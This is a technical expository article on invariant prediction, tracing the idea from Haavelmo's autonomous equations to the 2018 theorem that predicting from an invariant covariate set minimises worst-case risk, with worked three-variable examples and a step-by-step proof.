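# When predicting from an invariant set of covariates minimises worst-case risk

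## Causal models, worst-case risk and the idea of an invariant mechanism, 1943–2016

Invariant prediction is a way of forecasting an outcome when the conditions behind the training data may later change. The forecaster uses only the covariates (input variables) whose relation to the outcome stays the same under every change being considered, and drops the others even if they would improve the forecast on the training data. The approach combines an account from causal inference of which relations survive a change with the practice, from decision theory, of judging a rule by its worst performance over a range of conditions. Its central result is an optimality theorem published in 2018, but economists in the 1940s already worked with the underlying idea that the mechanism producing a variable can stay the same while everything around it changes.

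### Models, interventions and environments

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows are its descendants. Y is the outcome, X is the set of covariates that the predictor may use, and PA(Y) is the set of parents of Y. Because the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) start their account of invariance from this product in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*.

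An intervention replaces the assignment of one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged, so it changes only some factors in the product. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, regardless of its causes. A shift intervention keeps the old assignment and adds a fixed or random amount to it. A more drastic intervention replaces the mechanism with a new one, which may have different causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen allow all of these in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016), provided that none acts directly on Y.

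Each choice of interventions produces one joint distribution of (X, Y), called an environment and written e. Environments need not come from a laboratory. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the example of data from ten countries. He distinguishes these observed environments from the much larger class in which the predictor must work, such as all the other countries in the world.

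The risk R_e(f) of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there. With squared error, R_e(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²], where the expectation is over the distribution of environment e. The worst-case risk of f is the supremum (least upper bound) of R_e(f) over a class of environments, and a minimax predictor minimises this supremum.

### A three-variable example

Take three variables, with ε and η two independent noise terms, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of X1:

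X1 ~ N(0, 1)

Y = X1 + ε

X2 = Y + η

X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is a descendant of Y. X2 could be, for example, the reading of a noisy instrument that measures Y.

For squared error the best predictor is the conditional mean of Y given the covariates. X1 locates Y with an error of variance 1, and X2 locates it with a separate error, also of variance 1. Two equally precise and independent pieces of evidence deserve equal weight, which suggests (X1 + X2)/2. Its error is

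Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = (ε − η)/2,

with variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. To confirm that nothing does better, note that X2 = X1 + ε + η, and that ε − η has zero covariance with both X1 and ε + η. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the covariates contain no further information about the error. The parent predictor f_PA, which uses X1 alone, predicts Y by X1 and misses by ε, for a risk of 1. On the training distribution, then, leaving out X2 doubles the squared error.

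Now someone unplugs the instrument. X2 becomes noise with mean zero and variance v, independent of everything else, while the assignments of X1 and Y stay as they were. The combined predictor now misses by

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = X1/2 + ε − X2/2.

The three terms are independent and have variances 1/4, 1 and v/4, so the risk is 1.25 + v/4. It is 2 at v = 3 and 26.25 at v = 100, and it grows without limit as v increases. The parent predictor does not use X2, so its risk stays at 1.

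At v = 3 the intervention cannot be detected from X2 alone, because X2 has the same bell curve as in training, with variance 3. But X2 is no longer related to Y, and the risk of the combined predictor has quadrupled. Even at v = 0, when the instrument always reads zero, the risk is 1.25.

Changing the distribution of X1, however, does not affect the combined predictor's risk. Its error is still (ε − η)/2 whatever distribution X1 takes, so its risk remains 0.5. Whether a covariate is safe to use therefore depends on which interventions can happen, and any claim about the best predictor has to specify them.

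### Haavelmo's equations

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo raised the same issue for systems of economic equations in 1943. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, starts from a pair of equations in Haavelmo's paper, in which each variable affects the other:

Y = aX + ε1, X = bY + ε2.

The slope from a regression of Y on X differs from a. Bjerkholt (2010), in *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference*, reproduces Haavelmo's formula for the slope, which is (aσ2² + bσ1²)/(σ2² + b²σ1²), where σ1² and σ2² are the variances of the two error terms. When a = b = 0.5 and the variances are equal, the slope is 0.8.

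Haavelmo argued that the coefficient a is useful to a planner. If a government fixes X by decree, the second equation no longer applies but the first still does, and Y responds to X with slope 0.5. Haavelmo's own example had one equation for consumption, one for investment, and an identity making income their sum. If the government adjusts its spending to hold income at a chosen level, only the identity changes. The consumption equation, with the error term left out, then gives the right prediction of consumption under the policy, although it gives the wrong one for someone who merely observes income. Jakob Marschak, who became research director of the Cowles Commission in Chicago in 1943, called predicting the effects of policy "engineering" inference and predicting events nobody controls "meteorological" inference.

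Pearl regards Haavelmo's procedure, altering one equation and keeping the rest, as the basis of every current formalism of causal inference. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold turned it into wiping out the equation for the manipulated variable. The graphical version, which deletes the arrows into that variable, appeared in the 1990s, when the operation became known as the "do-operator". This operation is the hard intervention defined above.

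Economists call an equation autonomous if it holds while others change. The term autonomy does not appear in the 1943 paper. According to Bjerkholt, Haavelmo got the concept from Ragnar Frisch, for whom he had worked as a research assistant, and made it central to the longer treatise that he circulated in 1941 and published in 1944. Haavelmo illustrated it with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would yield an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the top speed, but a fault in any working part could upset that relation. The laws of friction and thermodynamics that govern the parts would still hold. Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, so a relation is more autonomous if it holds under a wider class of changes. Pearl's later term modularity means much the same thing.

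In Haavelmo's pair of equations, X and Y affect each other, and Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, object that acyclic graphs cannot in general handle such simultaneous causation. X is a parent of Y, and the equation for Y stays the same after the decree, but the slope of the regression of Y on X changes from 0.8 to 0.5. Bühlmann credits Haavelmo, "roughly speaking", with the insight that causal variables lead to invariance. For conditional distributions, which are what a predictor can learn from data, that insight holds only if Y does not affect its own causes.

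### Predicting along the arrows and against them

In machine learning, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) studied the simplest case, one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* asked whether it matters if a program predicts the effect from the cause or the cause from the effect. They assumed that the mechanism, meaning the distribution of the effect given the cause, contains no information about the distribution of the cause. If one of these distributions changes, there is then no reason to expect the other to change with it. They gave the example of gene splicing, whose basic machinery may well be the same across species with very different genomes.

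Suppose the task is to predict an effect Y from its cause X. The distribution of X may change, but the distribution of Y given X should stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a fitted rule may still need to change, because a rule fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the old inputs were common.

Many tasks instead require predicting a cause from its effect. A program that reads handwritten digits does this, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The distribution of images given the digit, P(X | Y), is stable, but the program needs the distribution of digits given the image. By Bayes' rule that equals P(X | Y)P(Y)/P(X), which changes whenever the frequencies of the digits change. Similarly, in the three-variable example, regressing Y on X2 alone gives a slope of 2/3 in training. Raising the variance of X1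 from 1 to 4 changes the slope to 5/6, even though the assignments of Y and X2 stay the same.

The 2012 paper states that it proves no theorems. Its independence principle is an empirical assumption about how nature is structured. In an SCM, by contrast, the assignments that an intervention does not target stay the same by definition, and the empirical assumption is that the chosen assignments match separate mechanisms in the world.

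In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) expect the covariates in a typical prediction problem to include causes of Y, effects of Y and variables that merely share a hidden cause with Y. They therefore require only a subset of the covariates to be invariant. A subset S is invariant if the conditional distribution of Y given the covariates in S is the same in every environment of the class. The invariant predictor f_S is the conditional mean of Y given those covariates.

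### Why the parents form an invariant set

Suppose the outcome is generated by Y = f_Y(X_PA, ε_Y), where X_PA are the parents of Y and ε_Y is its noise. The claim is that if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, the distribution of Y given its parents is the same in all of them.

1. No intervention touches Y, so in every environment e the outcome obeys Y = f_Y(X_PA, ε_Y) with the same function f_Y, and ε_Y has the same distribution.

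2. In every environment ε_Y is independent of the parents. The graph has no cycles, so no parent of Y is downstream of Y. Each parent is therefore a function of other variables' noise terms and of whatever the interventions put in, and all of these are independent of ε_Y.

3. Fix a value x for the parents. Then

P(Y ≤ y | X_PA = x) = P(f_Y(x, ε_Y) ≤ y | X_PA = x) = P(f_Y(x, ε_Y) ≤ y).

The first equality follows from substituting the known value x into the assignment, and the second follows from the independence in step 2. The last expression contains only f_Y and the distribution of ε_Y, and neither depends on e, which proves the claim.

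Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and it is short because the assumptions supply nearly all of the argument. Step 1 fails if an intervention changes the mechanism of Y. Step 2 fails if an unobserved variable affects both Y and one of its parents, or if there is feedback, as in Haavelmo's pair, where X contains ε1. Peters and colleagues, who prove the linear version, require the noise of Y to be independent only of the noise of its ancestors. Interventions on the covariates can be arbitrarily strong, and can even change the causal arrows among them, provided that the conditional distribution of Y given its parents stays the same.

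If an intervention pushes the parents to values that never occurred in training, the function f_Y still determines the outcome, but the training data do not show what f_Y does at those values. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid this problem by working with linear relations, which one can extend beyond the range of the data if the relations really are linear.

### Other invariant sets

The parents always form an invariant set, but other sets may be invariant too. The three-variable example has four possible sets of covariates, and which of them are invariant depends on which variables the interventions act on.

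| Covariates used | Best predictor in training | Training risk | Invariant if only X1 changes | Invariant if only X2 changes | Invariant if both may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | no | yes | no |
| X1 | X1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| X2 | 2·X2/3 | 0.67 | no | no | no |
| X1 and X2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |

The empty set passes the invariance test when only X2 changes, because X2 is downstream of Y and changing it does not affect Y. Y remains normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. Predicting from the empty set means always guessing the mean, which gives the same mean squared error however X2 changes, but twice the error of predicting from X1.

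The empty set can be invariant even when every intervention acts on a parent of Y, as an example from Peters and colleagues shows. Let Y = A + B + ε_Y and B = −A + ε_B, where A is pure noise with the same distribution as ε_B. Without intervention, A cancels and Y = ε_B + ε_Y. Setting A to 0 leaves this equation unchanged. Setting B to 0 instead gives Y = A + ε_Y, which has the same distribution because A and ε_B do. The distribution of Y is therefore the same in all three environments, although A and B are both parents of Y and each has been intervened on. This is rare, because it requires exact cancellation and an intervention that sets B to exactly its old mean. Any other value for B would shift the mean of Y, but A could be set to any value because B would cancel it.

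### From invariance back to causes

For seventy years, researchers took the causes as given and inferred stability from them. Peters and colleagues reversed the inference, using stability to learn about the causes. If the set of Y's parents is certain to be invariant, then testing which sets are invariant across several environments should reveal something about the parents.

Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, tests for each subset S of the covariates whether the relation between Y and S is the same in all observed environments. In a linear model this means the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of residuals. One version of the test fits a regression to all environments but one, predicts Y in the one left out, and checks whether the prediction errors are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares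 the mean and variance of its residuals between environments. The procedure then returns the covariates common to all the subsets that pass.

With probability at least 1 − α, every covariate that the procedure returns is a parent of Y. The proof is short. The true parents are an invariant set, so a test at level α wrongly rejects them with probability at most α. The procedure returns the intersection of all the sets that the test accepts, so if the test accepts the true parents, the intersection contains no other covariates. The analyst needs to know which data points belong to which environment, but not which variables the interventions affected.

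Peters and colleagues tested the procedure on real data from gene-knockout experiments. In one pair of genes they display, the activity of YMR321C varies clearly more in the knockout data than in the undisturbed cells, so the empty set fails. Given the activity of YPL273W, the difference between the two kinds of data is no longer significant. The procedure then returns YPL273W, unless another set that excludes it also passes, in which case it returns nothing.

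How many parents the procedure identifies depends on the environments, as the table above shows. If the observed changes affect only X1, the sets {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, and their intersection is {X1}, which is correct. If the changes affect only X2, the empty set and {X1} pass, and the intersection is empty. Peters and colleagues give general results for linear models with normal noise. Intervening separately on each covariate identifies all the parents, provided the interventions meet a condition that depends on their type. A hard intervention must set the variable to a value other than its old mean, a condition that the example with A and B violates. An intervention that only disturbs the variable's noise must change the mean or variance of that noise. In some graphs, a single intervention on the parent furthest downstream is enough, unless the coefficients are specially chosen. Interventions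 on descendants of Y only rule out those descendants. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the procedure identifies no parents.

This caution suits someone who wants to avoid false statements about causes, but it is less useful to a forecaster, because the procedure can return a set from which one should not predict. Suppose Y = X1 + ε and a second covariate is an exact copy of X1. When X1 changes, {X1} and {copy} are both invariant, and the procedure returns their intersection, which is empty. The empty set is not invariant, since the distribution of Y changes with X1.

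Invariance also does not guarantee an accurate prediction, or even a constant risk. If Y = X1 + X1·ε, the distribution of Y given X1 is the same in every environment, but the risk of the parent predictor is the mean of X1², which an intervention on X1 can make arbitrarily large. When several sets are invariant, their predictors can differ in accuracy, as the risks of 2 and 1 in the table show.

The comparison is harder with predictors that don't rely on an invariant set. The combined predictor (X1 + X2)/2 predicts badly when X2 turns into noise, but it is only one of infinitely many functions of X1 and X2. Another function might give X2 a small weight, or use it only when its value looks plausible, and so keep some of the gain in ordinary conditions while limiting the loss in bad ones. The proof that the parents are invariant does not rule out a function of this kind with a worst-case risk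 below 1. Ruling it out requires an argument about all functions of all the covariates at once, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues gave.

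## The theorem of 2018 and its proof

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues first posted their argument in 2015, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2018. They prove that no continuous function of the covariates has a lower worst-case risk than the invariant predictor f_S over a very large family of distributions. For any environment in the family, they construct a modified copy in which the covariates outside S carry no information about Y, and check that the copy also belongs to the family. No function can have lower risk than f_S in the copy, and f_S has the same risk there as in the original.

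*Causal transfer in Machine Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2016) stated the result for continuous functions only. The 2018 article first presents a simpler linear case as Theorem 1 and gives the general statement in an appendix as Theorem 4.

### The assumptions

The forecaster has data from D training environments, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call tasks, and must predict in a test environment whose outcomes are missing. X_S stands for the covariates in a set S and X_N for all the others. The theorem requires three assumptions.

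- A1: Y has the same conditional distribution given X_S in all D training environments.
- A1′: The test environment shares this conditional distribution.
- A2: The relation is linear, so that Y = α·X_S + ε in every environment, with the same coefficients α. The noise ε has mean zero and finite variance, is independent of X_S, and has the same distribution everywhere.

Under A1, f_S is the same function in every training environment, so the forecaster can pool the training data to estimate it. One can also test A1 by comparing regression residuals between environments, as in invariant causal prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare them with either the Levene test, which detects only differences in variance, or a more general kernel-based test of whether the residuals depend on the environment.

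No training data can test A1′, because it concerns outcomes that the forecaster has not seen. In the three-variable example, Y = X1 + ε and the instrument reading is X2 = Y + η. If the training environments differ only in the distribution of X1, both {X1} and {X1, X2} satisfy A1. If someone then unplugs the instrument, only {X1} satisfies A1′. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that when several sets satisfy A1 but only some satisfy A1′, the forecaster cannot tell from the data which ones do.

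Their own search procedure returns the set with the smallest validation error among those that pass the test of A1. Here, with enough data, that would be {X1, X2}, the set that fails after the unplugging. They accept this danger because they want accurate predictions. If all the training environments are identical, their procedure uses every covariate, whereas invariant causal prediction would use none.

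The justification for A1′ has to come from outside the training data. Someone who knows the causal graph, and knows that the interventions will not target Y, can choose the parents of Y, which then satisfy both assumptions. Alternatively, a few labelled outcomes from the test environment make A1′ testable.

### The statement

The theorem covers the family of all distributions of (X, Y) that have two properties:

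1. Y has the same conditional distribution given X_S as in training.
2. The distribution has a density with respect to a fixed product measure μ.

We call this family 𝒫_S. Condition 1 is A1′, used here to define a class of possible test environments. In condition 2, μ can be ordinary volume for continuous variables and a count of the possible values for discrete ones. "Product" means that μ combines a separate measure for each variable, so it does not force any relation between them.

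The family is very large. In the example with S = {X1}, X1 can have any density, and Y is always X1 + ε. X2 can depend on X1 and Y in any way that leaves the three variables with a joint density. For example, X2 could be an accurate reading of Y, a reading with the wrong sign, or pure noise.

Theorem 4 then states that if A1 holds and f_S is continuous, every continuous function f of all the covariates satisfies

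sup R_P(f) ≥ sup R_P(f_S),

where both suprema are over the distributions P in 𝒫_S and R_P is the expected squared error under P. Theorem 1 makes the same claim for linear functions f, under A1 and A2. Neither theorem mentions causes. They apply to any invariant set, and the family changes with the set.

### The proof, line by line

1. Take any continuous function f and any distribution Q in 𝒫_S, with density q. It is enough to find a distribution P in 𝒫_S under which f does at least as badly as f_S does under Q, that is, R_P(f) ≥ R_Q(f_S).

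2. Let P have the density

 p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y)·q(x_N).

Under P, the pair (X_S, Y) has the same joint distribution as under Q, and X_N has the same marginal distribution, but X_N is independent of the pair (X_S, Y). This step assumes only that the density q exists.

3. Check that P belongs to 𝒫_S. The joint distribution of X_S and Y is the same as under Q, so the conditional distribution of Y given X_S is also the same, and condition 1 holds. Condition 2 holds because μ is a product measure, so multiplying two marginal densities gives another density with respect to μ. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues leave this check to the reader. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, write it out.

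4. Write the risk of f under P as an integral over x_N of an inner integral:

 R_P(f) = ∫ q(x_N) [ ∫∫ (y − f(x_S, x_N))² q(x_S, y) dx_S dy ] dx_N.

The product form of p allows this separation, and we can integrate in either order because squared errors are never negative. For each fixed x_N, the function f(·, x_N) depends only on x_S, so the inner integral is the risk, under Q, of a predictor that uses only the covariates in S.

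5. No such predictor beats f_S. For any function g of X_S with finite risk,

 E_Q[(Y − g(X_S))²] = E_Q[(Y − f_S(X_S))²] + E_Q[(f_S(X_S) − g(X_S))²].

The cross term is zero because Y − f_S(X_S) has mean zero given X_S. This step uses squared error, for which the conditional mean is the best prediction. It also uses A1 and condition 1, which make f_S the conditional mean under Q as well as in training. The inner integral is therefore at least R_Q(f_S) for every value of x_N.

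6. Average over x_N. A quantity that is never below R_Q(f_S) has an average of at least R_Q(f_S), so R_P(f) ≥ R_Q(f_S).

7. Compare the suprema. P is in the family, so the worst-case risk of f is at least R_P(f), and hence at least R_Q(f_S). This is true for every Q in the family, so the worst-case risk of f is at least the supremum of R_Q(f_S) over Q, which is the worst-case risk of f_S. That completes the proof.

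The same steps prove the linear case. With x_N fixed, a linear function of all the covariates is a linear function of x_S plus a constant, so step 5 applies to it. A2 makes f_S linear, so f_S is one of the functions being compared.

P depends on Q but not on f, so the same P keeps every predictor's risk at or above R_Q(f_S). An opponent who picks the environment therefore does not need to know which predictor the forecaster has chosen, and the worst-case risk is the same whichever of them moves first.

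Without the product measure in condition 2, the theorem could fail. Suppose the family contained only distributions in which the instrument is perfect, so that X2 equals Y. Y would have the same distribution given X1 in all of them, so {X1} would be invariant and f_S would have a risk of 1. But predicting Y from X2 would have a risk of 0 in every distribution. The proof would fail at step 3, because making X2 independent of Y gives a distribution outside the family. Kühne and colleagues need the product structure only between the covariates in S and those outside it, and they place no restriction on how X_N relates to Y.

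### The construction in the three-variable example

Let S = {X1} and let Q be the training distribution. Since X2 has variance 3 in training, under P it is normal noise with variance 3, independent of X1 and Y. This is the same situation as in the earlier example of the unplugged instrument, and the combined predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has a risk of 2.

Step 4 computes that risk separately for each reading x2. The combined predictor's risk is then 1.25 + x2²/4, which always exceeds the risk of 1 from using X1 alone.

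The same calculation works for any predictor. Under P the noise ε is independent of both covariates, so

R_P(f) = 1 + E_P[(f(X1, X2) − X1)²].

Every departure from X1 increases the risk by the mean square of that departure. This applies even to cautious uses of X2, such as giving it a weight of only 0.1, or starting from X1 and moving halfway towards X2 but never by more than 1 unit.

| Predictor | Risk in training | Risk under P | Worst-case risk over 𝒫_S |
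|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.50 | 2 | unlimited |
| 0.9·X1 + 0.1·X2 | 0.82 | 1.04 | unlimited |
| X1 moved halfway to X2, by at most 1 | 0.53 | 1.52 | 3.60 |

The capped predictor keeps nearly all of the gain in training, and its worst-case risk is finite. The worst case occurs when the instrument always reads far from X1, on the opposite side of X1 from Y, so that every forecast moves a full unit in the wrong direction.

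The predictor with the small weight gains 0.18 in training and loses only 0.04 under P, so a forecaster who thought the two environments equally likely would prefer it to X1. Its worst-case risk is unbounded only because the family allows readings of any size. Theorem 4 supports choosing X1 for a forecaster who faces the whole family, which is a much stronger condition than facing a few broken instruments.

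The construction also removes more dependence than the proof requires. Steps 4 to 6 can be adapted to a distribution with density q(x_S, y)·q(x_N | x_S), in which X_N keeps its relation to X_S but is independent of Y given X_S. In the example, this means replacing X2 with X1 plus fresh normal noise with variance 2. The combined predictor's risk is then 1.5, three times its training value. X1 and X2 still have the same joint distribution as in training, so a forecaster could not detect the change from the covariates alone.

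### Ties, function classes and infinite risk

By Theorem 4, f_S minimises the worst-case risk, but other functions may minimise it too. If the noise has the same variance σ² at every value of X_S, no other continuous function does. Any such function differs from f_S somewhere, and its risk exceeds σ² in an environment where the covariates lie there and X_N is uninformative.

Another predictor can tie with f_S in worst-case risk when the noise variance is not constant. Suppose Y = X1 + ε/√(1 + X1²), so that the noise has variance 1 at X1 = 0 and less as |X1| grows. The predictor f_S, which again predicts Y by X1, has a worst-case risk of 1, which it approaches in environments where X1 is close to zero. The predictor X1 + X1/√(1 + X1²) has a risk of exactly 1 in every environment, so it ties with f_S in the worst case, although f_S has a lower risk in each environment.

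Other predictors tie with f_S in worst-case risk but have a lower risk in training. A forecaster can build one by moving the prediction a little towards a better guess based on X2 when X1 is far from zero. If the movement is small enough, the risk stays below 1 even when X2 is as misleading as possible. Theorem 4 gives no reason to prefer f_S to such a predictor.

The theorem also requires f_S to belong to the class of functions under comparison. Suppose Y = 1 + ε when X1 is positive and Y = ε otherwise, with noise variance 1. The conditional mean f_S jumps from 0 to 1 at X1 = 0, so it is not continuous and the theorem does not cover it. A continuous function takes nearly the same value just left and just right of the jump, so its worst-case risk over environments on either side is at least 1.25. Always guessing 1/2 achieves 1.25, so no continuous function has a lower worst-case risk, whereas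 f_S achieves 1. Kühne and colleagues remove the restriction by comparing all measurable functions, a class that includes step functions and practically any other function a forecaster could compute.

A2 serves the same purpose in Theorem 1. If Y = X1² + ε, no linear function stays close to the conditional mean as X1 moves away from zero, so every linear predictor has unbounded worst-case risk.

Theorem 4 also holds trivially if the worst-case risk of f_S is infinite. Let Y = X1 + √(1 + X1²)·ε, so that the variance of Y given X1 is 1 + X1². The risk of f_S in an environment is then 1 plus the mean of X1² there. This risk is finite in each environment because Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that every variable has a finite variance. But the family contains environments with ever larger values of X1, so the worst-case risk is infinite. By step 7, every other continuous function also has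 infinite worst-case risk. f_S is still a minimiser, but so are the combined predictor and the constant guess 17. Kühne and colleagues therefore assume in their version of the theorem that the worst-case risk of f_S is finite.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) describes a milder form of the problem for a finite number of environments. The environment with the noisiest outcomes can dominate the worst-case squared error, so the chosen predictor largely ignores the others. One remedy is to minimise the largest regret across environments, where regret is the predictor's risk in an environment minus the risk of the best predictor for that environment. In that paper's setting, the solution no longer depends on the noise levels.

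Using regret instead of risk does not fix Theorem 4 in the example with variance 1 + X1². In some environments of the family, Y can be predicted almost exactly from X2. The best predictor there has almost no error, so the regret of f_S is nearly 1 plus the mean of X1², which again has no upper bound. Subtracting the risk of f_S works better. Under P, the difference R_P(f) − R_P(f_S) equals the mean of (f − f_S)², which cannot be negative. So even when every worst-case risk is infinite, no other predictor has a lower risk than f_S in every environment of the family.

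### Performance on average

A forecaster may care more about average performance than about the worst case. For this situation, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare the invariant predictor with ordinary least squares fitted to the pooled training data with all the covariates (Proposition 2).

The model is linear with normal variables. The outcome is Y = α·X_S + ε, where the variables in X_S are independent of one another. One further covariate, Z = γY + η, is a child of Y. Only the coefficient γ differs between environments, and its values in the training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution with variance Σ². The variances of ε, η and α·X_S are σ², σ_η² and V.

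Let m be the average of γ over the training environments and b the weight that pooled least squares gives to Z. The pooled weights on X_S are then (1 − bm)α, and in a test environment with coefficient γ the pooled predictor misses by

b(m − γ)·α·X_S + (1 − bγ)ε − bη.

The invariant predictor always misses by ε, so its risk is σ² in every environment and does not vary at all. If γ has mean zero, averaging the squared pooled error over γ gives σ² plus

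b²[(Σ² + m²)V + Σ²σ² + σ_η²].

No term in the bracket is negative, so on average pooling does no better than the invariant predictor, whatever values γ took in training (Proposition 2). The two predictors coincide when b = 0, which happens when the training coefficients average zero. In 10,000 simulations with two training environments, the pooled predictor's error was systematically higher than the invariant predictor's, and it grew with Σ².

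When γ has mean zero, Z is uncorrelated with Y over the whole population of environments. Pooled least squares gives weight to Z only because the coefficients in the few training environments happened not to cancel. As the number of training environments grew, m would approach zero, and so would the weight on Z.

If γ has a non-zero mean, Z is useful on average, and pooling can give a lower average risk than the invariant predictor. In the three-variable example, with V, σ² and σ_η² all equal to 1, suppose that γ was 1 in every training environment. Pooling then gives the combined predictor (X1 + X2)/2. If γ varies around 1 with variance Σ² in new environments, the average risk of the combined predictor is 0.5 + 0.5·Σ². The invariant predictor's risk is 1, so it has the lower average risk only when Σ² > 1.

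For a general mean μ and b ≠ 0, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average when

Σ² ≥ [2μσ²/b − (μ − m)²V − μ²σ² − σ_η²]/(V + σ²).

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues print the last term of this threshold as +σ_η/(V + σ²), but it should be −σ_η²/(V + σ²). With the numbers above, the printed formula gives a threshold of 2 instead of 1.

Proposition 2 is much narrower than Theorem 4 because it compares f_S with only one linear rule. A non-linear rule can have lower average risk than f_S even when γ has mean zero, because a value of Z far from zero, in either direction, suggests that Y is also far from zero. If X1 is 3, for example, a very large positive or negative Z makes it more likely that Y is above 3. A forecaster who knew how γ varies could use this information to lower the average risk below σ².

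In practice, the gain from using an invariant set depends on how much the environments differ. On the School dataset, the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues did no better or worse than pooling, and they suspect that the dataset's tasks are too similar.

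## From families of distributions to interventions, 2018–2023

Theorem 4 is about a family of distributions, but later papers usually cite it as a result about interventions. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) cites it as covering linear models and all interventions that do not act on Y. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) cites it as covering all hard interventions on the covariates. The theorem as stated does not exactly cover either class. But when S is the set of Y's parents, a short argument connects the family to interventions.

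### Every member of the family as an intervention

Let S = PA(Y), and write 𝒫_PA for the family. One can factorise the density of any member in the order parents, outcome, other covariates:

p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S)·p(y | x_S)·q(x_N | x_S, y).

The middle factor must be the same as in training, by condition 1. The outer two are free. The following intervention produces this distribution:

1. Replace the mechanisms of the parents so that they jointly follow q(x_S), using new randomness that is independent of ε_Y.
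2. Leave the assignment of Y alone. The parents are still independent of ε_Y, so Y follows p(y | x_S).
3. Replace the mechanisms of all the other covariates so that they follow q(x_N | x_S, y). The new mechanisms may read Y as well as its parents.

Within steps 1 and 3, the variables can be drawn one at a time, each conditional on those before it, so the resulting SCM has no cycles.

Conversely, an intervention on the covariates leaves p(y | x_S) unchanged, by the proof that the parents form an invariant set. If the new distribution has a density and finite variances, it belongs to 𝒫_PA. Among distributions with these two properties, 𝒫_PA therefore contains exactly those that replacing the covariates' mechanisms can produce.

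Some of these interventions may be physically impossible. If W causes X1 and X1 causes Y, then W is not a parent of Y, so 𝒫_PA contains distributions in which W responds to Y. This is impossible if W is last year's rainfall. Removing such distributions would not change the conclusion. The risk of f_PA depends only on Y and its parents, so letting W respond to Y cannot raise it, and the lower bound for the other predictors comes from environments in which the non-parents are independent noise.

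The translation can fail for other invariant sets. In the three-variable example, where Y = X1 + ε and X2 = Y + η, the empty set is invariant if only X2 changes. By Theorem 4, always predicting 0 then has a worst-case risk of 2, the lowest possible over all distributions in which Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. But this family includes distributions in which X1 varies independently of Y, and no intervention on the covariates produces those. Under interventions on X2 alone, predicting from X1 has a lower risk of 1.

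### Point interventions

If μ is ordinary volume (Lebesgue measure), a hard intervention on a continuous covariate produces a distribution outside 𝒫_PA, because a single value has volume zero and so the distribution has no density. One could give μ extra mass at countably many values, but not at every real number.

If an intervention fixes all the covariates, a direct argument replaces the theorem. Let it set X to x, with x_PA the values of the parents. Any predictor f then issues the single number f(x), and its risk is

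Var(Y | X_PA = x_PA) + (f(x) − f_PA(x_PA))².

No predictor has a lower risk than f_PA in any such environment, so f_PA is minimax for any set of intervention values. This holds even if the variance differs from one value to another.

Predicting from an invariant set minimises worst-case risk only if the interventions act directly on the non-parents. If an intervention sets X1 to 3 but leaves the instrument connected, then X2 = 3 + ε + η, and the combined predictor (X1 + X2)/2 still has a risk of 0.5.

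### Causality as robustness in linear models

In his 2018 lecture, Bühlmann stated the intervention version as an equation for linear predictors b·X:

argmin over b of max over e in F of E[(Y^e − b·X^e)²] = causal parameter.

The causal parameter, β, contains the coefficients of the parents in the assignment of Y, and zeros for all other covariates. F contains every perturbation that leaves the assignment of Y and the distribution of Y's noise unchanged, and keeps that noise independent of Y's parents. This condition does not restrict the non-parents, so they may depend on Y, as in 𝒫_PA. It also does not require a density, so F includes point interventions.

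Bühlmann's accompanying proposition establishes that the parents are invariant under F. The minimax equation needs one more step, which is easy for linear predictors. Take any b ≠ β and set the covariates to x = t(b − β) for some number t. The predictor misses by ε_Y − t‖b − β‖², so its risk is

σ² + t²‖b − β‖⁴,

where σ² is the variance of ε_Y. This grows without limit as t increases, while the risk of β stays at σ². For the combined predictor, b − β is (−1/2, 1/2). The intervention sets X1 to −t/2 and X2 to t/2, the forecast is always 0, and the risk is 1 + t²/4.

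Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, emphasised that one can start from the robustness problem and find the causal coefficients as its solution. As Bing and colleagues report the result, the causal predictor is the only solution in the linear case when the class of distributions includes those produced by interventions of arbitrary strength on all variables except Y. Bühlmann hoped that treating causality as risk minimisation might ease some of the difficulties of searching for causal graphs. The approach still requires causal assumptions, because someone has to specify which distributions can arise without changing the mechanism of Y.

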